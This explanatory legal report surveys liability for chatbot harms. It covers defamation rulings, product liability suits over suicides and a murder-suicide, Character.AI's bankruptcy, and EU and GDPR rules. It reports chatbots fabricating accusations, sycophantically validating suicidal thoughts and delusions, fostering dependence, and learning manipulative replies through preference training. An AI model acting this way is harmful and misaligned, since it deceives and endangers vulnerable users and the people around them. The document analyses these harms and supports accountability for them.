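The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The tribunal also did not consider how much care is reasonable with a system that nobody can fully predict.

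The chatbot was also answering on the airline's behalf about the airline's own fares. ChatGPT doesn't represent OpenAI when it gives general advice, so a user who relies on that advice may have a harder case. In one ongoing case, a Californian accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how reliable ChatGPT's business and legal advice is, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026).

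### A false accusation that nobody believed

The plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI* was the subject of ChatGPT's false statement rather than the user who prompted it. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a fabricated allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds.

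One reason the court gave, quoted in the legal scholar Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

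Secondly, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was careless because OpenAI knew it would produce falsehoods, which is close to the view that deploying a chatbot is enough to make a company liable for what it says. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however much care it took. Walters needed to show what a reasonably careful publisher would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of this. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He didn't challenge the evidence of OpenAI's expert, who said the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors.

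Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The warnings mattered on the first two grounds, mostly because this particular reader understood them. Goldman points out that these cases would be pointless if such disclaimers were always sufficient. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust chatbots more. A company that advertises its chatbot as an expert assistant will also find it harder to argue that no reasonable person would believe the chatbot's output.

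### Two decisions from 2026

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich took a stricter view (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overview, the generated summary at the top of its search results, had falsely linked two related publishing companies to subscription scams. Google argued that it was only presenting other people's content. The court found that the summary was Google's own statement, because it opened with a "Yes" confirming the alleged scam and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms.

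The court also rejected the argument that users could follow the links and check, because the summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable and the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every answer. Without liability for Google, it added, the publishers would have had little protection, since they couldn't sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made. This reasoning offers a practical answer to the responsibility gap by making the company that offers the AI answerable for statements nobody else made.

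The decisions in Munich and Georgia conflict less than they seem to. Walters wanted damages, which required proof of fault. The German publishers, who had already complained to Google, obtained a temporary order telling it to stop, which requires no fault under German law. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has said it will appeal. It adds that Google could withdraw the summaries from Germany, but that a chatbot company that withdrew its generated answers would have no service left.

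In July the Delaware Superior Court allowed another American defamation claim to proceed in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck says Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. The judge declined to follow *Walters*, which had been decided only after both sides had produced evidence, and left the effect of Google's warnings to be decided later. Starbuck also says he sent Google's legal department two notices before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. A specific complaint makes it harder for a company to claim that it had no way of knowing.

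Part of Starbuck's case rests on the chatbot's alleged admissions that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and had given false statements to 2,843,917 users. Google says that manipulative prompts produced the alleged admission of bias. The judge wouldn't assume this without evidence, but an agreeable chatbot might well confess to bias if a user already suspected it. Starbuck's case has only passed an early stage, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that Walters got past the same stage before he lost.

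### What personalisation would change

None of these decisions depended on a stored user profile. If Air Canada's chatbot had had access to Moffatt's travel history, relying on its answer would have been even more reasonable, because the answer would have seemed to take account of Moffatt's circumstances. But the profile might also have given the airline a defence. Suppose a customer once described a neighbour as "like a mother to me", the system saved the neighbour as a close relative, and the chatbot promised a bereavement fare when she died. The airline could fairly blame a customer who had claimed the relationship to get the discount, but not one who had made the remark months earlier and never saw what the system inferred from it.

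Evidence would also be harder to obtain. Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had said with a screenshot, but a screenshot doesn't show which memories influenced a reply. The company may be the only party with a record of them. When Air Canada failed to produce evidence about the correct fare, the tribunal assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. A court could make the same assumption about a company that failed to produce a user's profile.

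The Munich court's reasoning would need some adjustment, since Google would no longer be the only one influencing the answer. A company could argue that Martin was the source of the accusation against his sister. That argument is plausible if the chatbot only reminded him of what he had said, but much less so if it turned his suspicion into "Yes, she took the money".

In a case like *Walters*, a reader whose suspicions had shaped the chatbot's answer would be more likely than Riehl to believe it. The claimant might also have better evidence of carelessness, because researchers have now measured how much profiles and memories increase sycophancy in different models. Those studies test whether models agree with users' mistakes, not whether they make false accusations, so they would support a claim of carelessness but not prove it.

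Damage could be harder to prove. Tedone notes that English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is difficult to show when only a few people see a statement. But a false accusation that reaches only Martin could make his sister lose her place in the family. She may also never find out, because she can't see his conversations, and asking the same chatbot from her own account wouldn't show her what it had told him. Starbuck, by contrast, could question Google's chatbot himself, keep the answers and complain to the company.

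## Can people harmed by a chatbot recover damages from its maker?

Martin's sister could lose her place in the family over a false accusation, but product liability law would be of little use to her. That law requires makers and sellers to pay for injuries caused by defective products, and courts don't usually count a family rift as an injury. Most of the people now suing chatbot companies under it are relatives of users who died, or users who say a chatbot made them seriously ill. Some have agreed to settle, but as of early December 2026 there were no reports of a verdict in any of these cases, or of a ruling on whether a chatbot's design was defective.

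In the United States, strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless, covers products but generally not services, so a claimant relying on it generally has to show that the chatbot is a product. The claimant must also show that the design was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The company may still argue that the claim is barred by Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, or by the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Companies usually raise these defences early, because a judge can dismiss a case on them before either side has gathered evidence.

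### Is a chatbot a product or a service?

Someone harmed by a service, such as a haircut, generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider didn't take reasonable care. Makers of products, such as toasters, face a stricter rule, partly because they can foresee hazards that buyers can't, insure against them and spread the cost among customers. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending the stricter rule to social media, traces this reasoning to the California judge Roger Traynor in the 1940s.

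Software does not fit neatly into the legal category of either product or service. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as a tangible object, but intangible things can count if people buy and use them in a similar way. California courts have treated electricity as a product, for example. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), but decisions about apps have varied. One California court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while another, in a case about Snapchat, called the choice a "false dichotomy". A federal court declined to classify whole platforms and instead considered whether individual features, such as parental controls, resembled products.

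OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Personalisation gives this label some support. A Los Angeles court reasoned that services are usually shaped to the customer's needs instead of mass-produced, and a chatbot with a memory shapes its replies to one person. Responding to the same argument about social media, SCOCAblog argues that every user gets the same software, even if it shows each of them something different, and that no employee exercises judgement on the customer's behalf. This response is convincing for a memory feature, which runs on the same code for everyone. It would be less convincing for a model trained on one person's ratings, because the model itself would then differ between users.

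If a court accepts that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, a claim against its maker may still succeed, because claimants usually allege negligence as well as product liability. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the court dismissed the product liability claims on the ground that social media platforms are services, but in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore goes too far in predicting that the service label will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it.

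The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for the design of an online service without applying strict liability. It doesn't establish that an app is a product, and it doesn't bind the courts hearing chatbot cases. It also concerned platforms that mostly display other people's posts, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the replies.

### When is an agreeable design defective?

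A design defect is a flaw in how a product was designed, present in every unit sold. California has two tests for it, and a claimant can rely on either:

- **Consumer expectations.** The design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- **Risk and benefit.** The design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would cost. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater.

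The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, argue that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A company can reply that people use chatbots too differently to share an ordinary expectation. The K.G.M. court accepted a similar argument about social media and rejected both tests. SCOCAblog objects that this confuses what each user sees with the system that produces it. Few people would expect a saved note about their sister to make a chatbot less willing to correct them, even if they disagree about what it should say about her.

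The second test is a comparison. In outline, a design fails if

harm that a safer design would prevent > cost of the change + benefits that users would lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching off a chatbot's memory whenever a conversation showed signs of a crisis would prevent ten serious injuries a year, each valued by a court at $2 million. If the change cost $3 million and users lost $5 million worth of convenience, the existing design would be defective, because the $20 million in injuries exceeds the $8 million needed to prevent them. But if 800 million users each lost ten cents' worth of convenience, that loss would total $80 million and the design would not be defective. Jurors don't do this calculation, but a company with a huge number of satisfied users can still argue that their combined convenience outweighs the injuries.

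Claimants can point to evidence that safer designs exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile makes some models much more sycophantic but has little effect on others, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. This evidence does not show that a different design would have prevented a particular injury, but it makes it harder for a maker to argue that it could have done nothing about sycophancy.

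Companies may also argue that the test doesn't suit language models. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. If nobody programmed a reply, it is hard to identify the design decision behind it. But a claimant doesn't have to explain every word. People at the company decided whether memory would be on by default, which ratings to train on and how the system would respond when a user seemed to be in danger, and a jury can judge those decisions.

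### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

A claimant in California must persuade the jury that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the harm. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, notes that courts will have to decide this case by case, because many factors influence a suicide.

In cases about toxic chemicals, courts sometimes estimate the chance that an exposure caused one person's illness from the risks in two groups:

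probability of causation = (risk with exposure − risk without exposure) / risk with exposure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users had a psychotic episode in a year, compared with two in every 100,000 similar people who didn't use one. The chatbot would then be responsible for (3 − 2) / 3, or 33%, of the users' episodes. No single user could win on that figure alone, because each episode would more likely have had another cause. The figure would pass 50% only if chatbot use more than doubled the risk. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

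Chatbot cases depend more on what happened to one person, and the conversations record this in unusual detail. A lawyer can show how a user's beliefs changed between March and April, and what the chatbot said during that time. But the same record may also show that the user was already ill, or that the chatbot repeatedly recommended getting help.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions, such as when the defendant caused the person's state of mind. Violence against others raises a similar problem. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That would be harder for a company to argue if its system had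 saved notes about a user's violent plans or delusions, even if no employee had read the notes.

### Do Section 230 and the First Amendment block the claim?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Claimants can argue that a chatbot's reply comes from the company, because the company's own model generated it, and that the statute doesn't protect a company for content it helped to create. They can also argue that their claim concerns a design feature rather than anyone's words. A federal appeals court accepted this kind of argument in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed.

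A company can reply that the user wrote the prompt and other people wrote the training text. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot only repeats what it has been told, as when it reminds Martin of his own suspicion. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* considers a Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed, which seems right for text that a model composes.

The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle, because it can protect a company's own speech. Calvert argues that it covers chatbot output. If courts agree, most injury claims would fail unless the claimant could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. That test requires speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, and a chatbot probably has no such intention. The argument doesn't depend on giving chatbots rights, because people have a right to receive speech. Without some protection, a state could punish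 a company for political answers the state disliked.

Claimants respond that a statistical model expresses nobody's ideas, and that many of their complaints don't concern ideas anyway. The second argument works better for some features than for others. A company could check users' ages or leave memory off by default without changing any opinion that its chatbot expresses. But a less agreeable chatbot would say different things, so a claim that a chatbot is too agreeable is partly a complaint about what it says. A company can therefore defend sycophancy as speech more easily than any other part of the design, even though it may be the most troubling part.

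### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long, intimate conversations with the platform's companion chatbots. Her lawyers call the case the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for the purposes of Garcia's product liability claims, because the allegations focused on specific design features. She also held that the company could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that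 point.

She therefore didn't decide that chatbots in general are products, or that their output can never be speech. She also didn't decide whether the design was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. In July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal early, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling.

According to Calvert, news broke in January 2026 that Character Technologies, its founders and Google were likely to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) describes Garcia's suit as settled. A settlement can compensate a family years before a trial and its appeals would, but the questions that Conway postponed are then left for another case.

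### Raine and the coordinated cases in California

That case may be the one Matthew and Maria Raine brought in San Francisco in 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam. Calvert quotes their allegations that ChatGPT "became Adam's closest confidant", validated his most self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. They claim both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings.

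OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in a court filing that he had shown significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI adds in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. The referrals are relevant but don't settle the matter, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and still validate suicidal thoughts. A jury would need to consider the referrals alongside ChatGPT's other replies to Adam.

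OpenAI's answer also attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. In California, misuse completely defeats a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury may reduce the damages in proportion to the user's share of the fault. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it could not foresee a teenager confiding in a chatbot that already had prepared responses for users in distress. It would have a stronger argument about a user who deliberately got around its safeguards, although designing safeguards includes foreseeing such attempts.

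In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but each claimant must still prove their own injury. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

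The group that asked for coordination alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to make people psychologically dependent. The features they blamed included "heightened sycophancy", a human-like manner and "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details". Because memory is part of the alleged defect, this litigation concerns personalisation more directly than *Garcia* did.

The research supports only part of that allegation. Most models agree with users more readily when they have the user's profile. But in the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving a chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to people's emotional health. OpenAI could cite that result, and the claimants could reply that a trial of the general population, with sessions of five to ten minutes, is little guide to what happens when someone in crisis talks to a chatbot for hours. Neither side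 can establish from averages how memory affected one person's conversations. They would need to know which memories the system supplied, and when.

Progress has been slow. The February order paused all the cases until a trial judge took over. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more private suits followed in October, and their lawyers expect them to join the group, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Several state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that week. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial date had been reported.

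### Two suits over the Soelberg deaths

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The bank representing Adams's estate sued in California state court, and its suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Fortune (2025) reports that the suit also names Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, and alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. She alleges that over several months ChatGPT assured him he wasn't crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

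OpenAI asked the federal court to pause or dismiss Lyons's case, arguing that it was too similar to the one in the state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that a design that encouraged a user to harm somebody else might differ from one that encouraged him to harm himself. OpenAI might also have known about one of these risks and not the other, which would affect whether it should have warned people. Seeborg's ruling allows the two cases to run side by side, but does not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether the allegations were true.

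Adams's estate has an advantage on misuse. California allows bystanders to sue over defective products, and nobody has suggested that she chose ChatGPT's settings or ignored its warnings. But her estate has to trace the harm from the chatbot's replies through her son's illness to his decision to attack her, and a jury could find that his decision was the real cause. Lyons doesn't have to account for a third party's decision, but OpenAI can argue that Soelberg was at least partly responsible for what he did.

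### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

A claimant who wins damages can collect them only if the company can pay. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating under court supervision while it looks for a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company lists "potential litigation related liabilities" as one cause of the bankruptcy, along with high costs and dealings with regulators.

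A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims normally become unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy:

share recovered = (money available − secured debts − costs) / total unsecured claims.

Character.AI has more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney's money would buy a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property, so other bids could add to it. If creditors owed $50 million shared only Disney's $20 million, and none of it went to secured debts or costs, they would receive 40 cents on the dollar. Another $30 million in injury claims would reduce everyone's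 share to 25 cents.

If the maker goes bankrupt, claimants may do better to pursue other defendants, such as Google or the founders, because the bankruptcy pause on lawsuits doesn't normally cover those defendants. An insurance policy may also cover some claims. Families who have already received their settlement money are much safer than those still waiting for it. A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take over the chatbots without taking on the old claims.

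The bankruptcy weakens a traditional argument for strict liability, that the manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost. A large company probably can, but a start-up may run out of money before the first trial unless the law requires it to carry insurance.

### The European Union's new rules

EU legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still debating. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product, including, according to its preamble, AI systems and software used over the internet. Calling ChatGPT a "software-based service" would therefore not exempt it. A manufacturer that was careful is still liable for a defective product.

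The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under rules from 1985. Chatbots change constantly, and a substantial enough update can count as a new product, so courts may have to decide which version of a chatbot injured someone and whether the directive covers that version.

The directive doesn't remove the distinction between software and its output. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held similarly, under the old rules, that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a bad reply is also information. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the reply, much as Garcia argued in Florida.

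A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. The last factor could apply to a chatbot whose memory makes it more agreeable over time, if a court accepts that storing notes about a user counts as learning.

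Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The preamble describes such psychological harm as affecting a person's general state of health and potentially requiring treatment. A psychotic episode could qualify, but loneliness, embarrassment or a lost friendship would not. Martin's sister would therefore have no claim unless the accusation made her ill. Whether bereaved relatives can recover money for their grief depends on each country's law.

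The rules on evidence may matter most for personalised chatbots. If a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include the user's stored profile, the memories that the system supplied with a particular question, and the company's own tests for sycophancy. American claimants can already demand such material before trial, but claimants in many European countries have had much less access to it. The company can also ask for evidence, which might include the rest of the user's chats.

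The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
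| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is meant for systems like language models, since few claimants could explain how one produced a reply. Claimants would still need to show that a defect or a causal link was likely, and for psychological harm the causal link is harder to show. A court might accept that a chatbot's constant agreement was a defect but remain unsure that it caused a claimant's psychosis, because psychosis often begins at the same age in people who have never used a chatbot.

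The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In most cases it can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. A company releasing a chatbot in 2027 would struggle to prove this for sycophancy, which researchers have been measuring for years. A court may reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, but the company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for an injury.

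## What do statutes and regulators forbid or require?

Regulators can fine a company or order it to change its product before anyone can prove an injury, whereas a claim for damages has to wait until somebody is hurt. Several laws now give regulators this power over chatbots, but most concern disclosure, crises or children, and few limit what a company may do with a user's profile.

| Rule | In force since | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
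|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | February 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (disclosure) | August 2026 | Mainly companies that supply AI systems | The same |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Data protection authorities and courts |
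| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | The state attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | People injured by a violation, who can sue |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, and Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind courts, divide it into four conditions:

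- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

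All four must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

The first condition is easy to meet. It covers the company that supplies a chatbot and any business that uses one in its work, but not a private user such as Martin. Releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt it.

The European Commission holds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, although "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require human intent. For example, a system might learn in preference training that manipulative replies earn better ratings, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it doesn't require the secrecy that Susser and colleagues consider essential to manipulation.

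For the third condition, authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets. This test could miss a personalised chatbot that treats most people well and a few badly. The guidelines therefore allow an authority to examine the effect on a specific person when the manipulation is highly tailored.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, possibly leading to suicidal behaviour. Brief and reversible effects may not qualify unless they happen often. A harm that would be minor for an adult may be significant for a child.

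The maximum fine for a company is

the larger of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €700 million. Because the penalties are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

### A chatbot that nobody meant to be sycophantic

If a company released an update today like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, its good intentions alone would not be a defence. But the European Commission also says that "merely incidental" manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. After the GPT-4o update, a company that didn't test for sycophancy before launch would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

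A chatbot that occasionally makes false statements may not count as deceptive, particularly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. This exception gives less protection to a company whose chatbot keeps confirming a user's delusions about their health.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a sycophantic chatbot mostly supports what users already want to do. If Martin had already decided not to apologise when he asked the chatbot, it didn't cause him to make a different decision. An authority would need evidence that he would have changed his mind without the chatbot's support. Experiments comparing approving and critical chatbots suggest that some people would, but they don't show whether Martin is one of them.

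His quarrel with his sister would also probably fall short of significant harm, but a psychotic episode could qualify. The company might then blame events outside the chatbot. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee a user's depression when it results from personal problems the provider does not know about. A memory feature could weaken this argument, because the system may have stored those problems.

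Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act's ban on manipulation can deal with harm that builds up slowly. He discusses a Belgian man whose widow blamed his suicide on six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot allegedly mirrored and reinforced his despair about the environment. In such a case, each conversation can seem insignificant, and when the user is already ill, it is difficult to show what the chatbot contributed.

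Krook also expects purpose to be hard to prove, but he describes the ban as covering only techniques with the "objective" of distorting behaviour. The enacted text adds "or the effect", which removes much of that difficulty. His point about causation still holds. The ban could plausibly apply to a chatbot that drew someone into a severe crisis, but probably not to most everyday sycophancy.

### Which weaknesses count?

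Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, even without a manipulative technique. According to Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the vulnerability must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The prohibition applies only if the system also distorts behaviour, or is intended to, in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. The Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives people living in extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable group.

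This ban could cover a chatbot that exploited a 13-year-old's inexperience, or one that exploited a severe mental illness if the illness amounted to a disability. But it doesn't list loneliness, a recent divorce or the fear of failure that ChatGPT might save as a memory. Krook cites an open letter from academics who objected that everyone is vulnerable to manipulation by chatbots, not just the groups listed in the law.

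Article 5(1)(a) partly fills this gap. The Commission's examples of manipulative techniques include highly persuasive messages tailored using an individual's personal data. Under this provision, the user's weakness doesn't have to fit a legal category, but an authority would have to prove the manipulation.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply regardless of a system's risk category. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

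This duty helps people who might mistake a chatbot for a person, but it does little about sycophancy. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI, they trusted the reply less, but it influenced them just as much.

Krook goes further and argues that labels could deepen trust. He cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI. Other studies he cites found that people distrusted advice from algorithms, so the effect probably depends on the setting. He has better support for his claim that people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know exactly what it is, as users of the original Eliza did in the 1960s.

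Martin already knows he is talking to a machine, but he may not know that a saved note about his sister shaped its answer. Article 50 doesn't require the company to tell him about the note.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the European Union's AI Act in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July and gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems. Some of those deadlines moved to August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*, but most disclosure duties stayed on schedule.

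The delay makes little difference to most companion chatbots, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. An exception is a chatbot that recognises emotions from biometric data, which may include a user's face or voice. Inferring sadness from what somebody types generally wouldn't count.

The amendments matter more for enforcement. The EU's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A national authority concerned about one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. A companion app built on another company's model would normally remain under national supervision.

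The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They didn't ban systems that foster emotional dependence. A member state and several other respondents had raised concerns about AI companions and mental health chatbots, which the European Commission considered in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published that May. The Commission concluded that the existing bans may already cover the most harmful of these systems and that it should monitor the rest.

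The Commission had little experience to draw on, because enforcement of Article 5 was not due to begin until 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the date a year earlier, but reports that nobody had announced any enforcement about a year after the bans took effect. The lack of early cases is therefore weak evidence of how far the ban extends.

### Data protection and the user's profile

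The GDPR comes closest to regulating personalisation itself, because a chatbot can't remember a user without processing personal data. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as their health, interests or behaviour. A memory system that infers that a user fears failure fits this definition well.

Krook thinks these rules could protect people from some of the worst manipulation, because users who refuse consent deny the chatbot the information it would exploit. But he overstates the role of consent, since the GDPR also lets companies process data when they need it to perform a contract or have a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's. Explicit consent matters more for sensitive information, such as health, religion and political opinions, which companies can otherwise process only under a few narrow exceptions.

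Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This fits a case where a bank's software refuses a loan. When a chatbot advises Martin not to apologise, a court might well find that Article 22 doesn't apply, because Martin makes the decision himself.

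Ordinary data protection rules may have more effect. A company must collect no more data than its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary. Krook suggests that this makes it harder to justify storing conversations for months or years, although a companion company could answer that it sells a lasting relationship. Users can also ask to see their data, correct it or have it erased, but Jarin and colleagues found that deletion from chatbots' memory is often incomplete.

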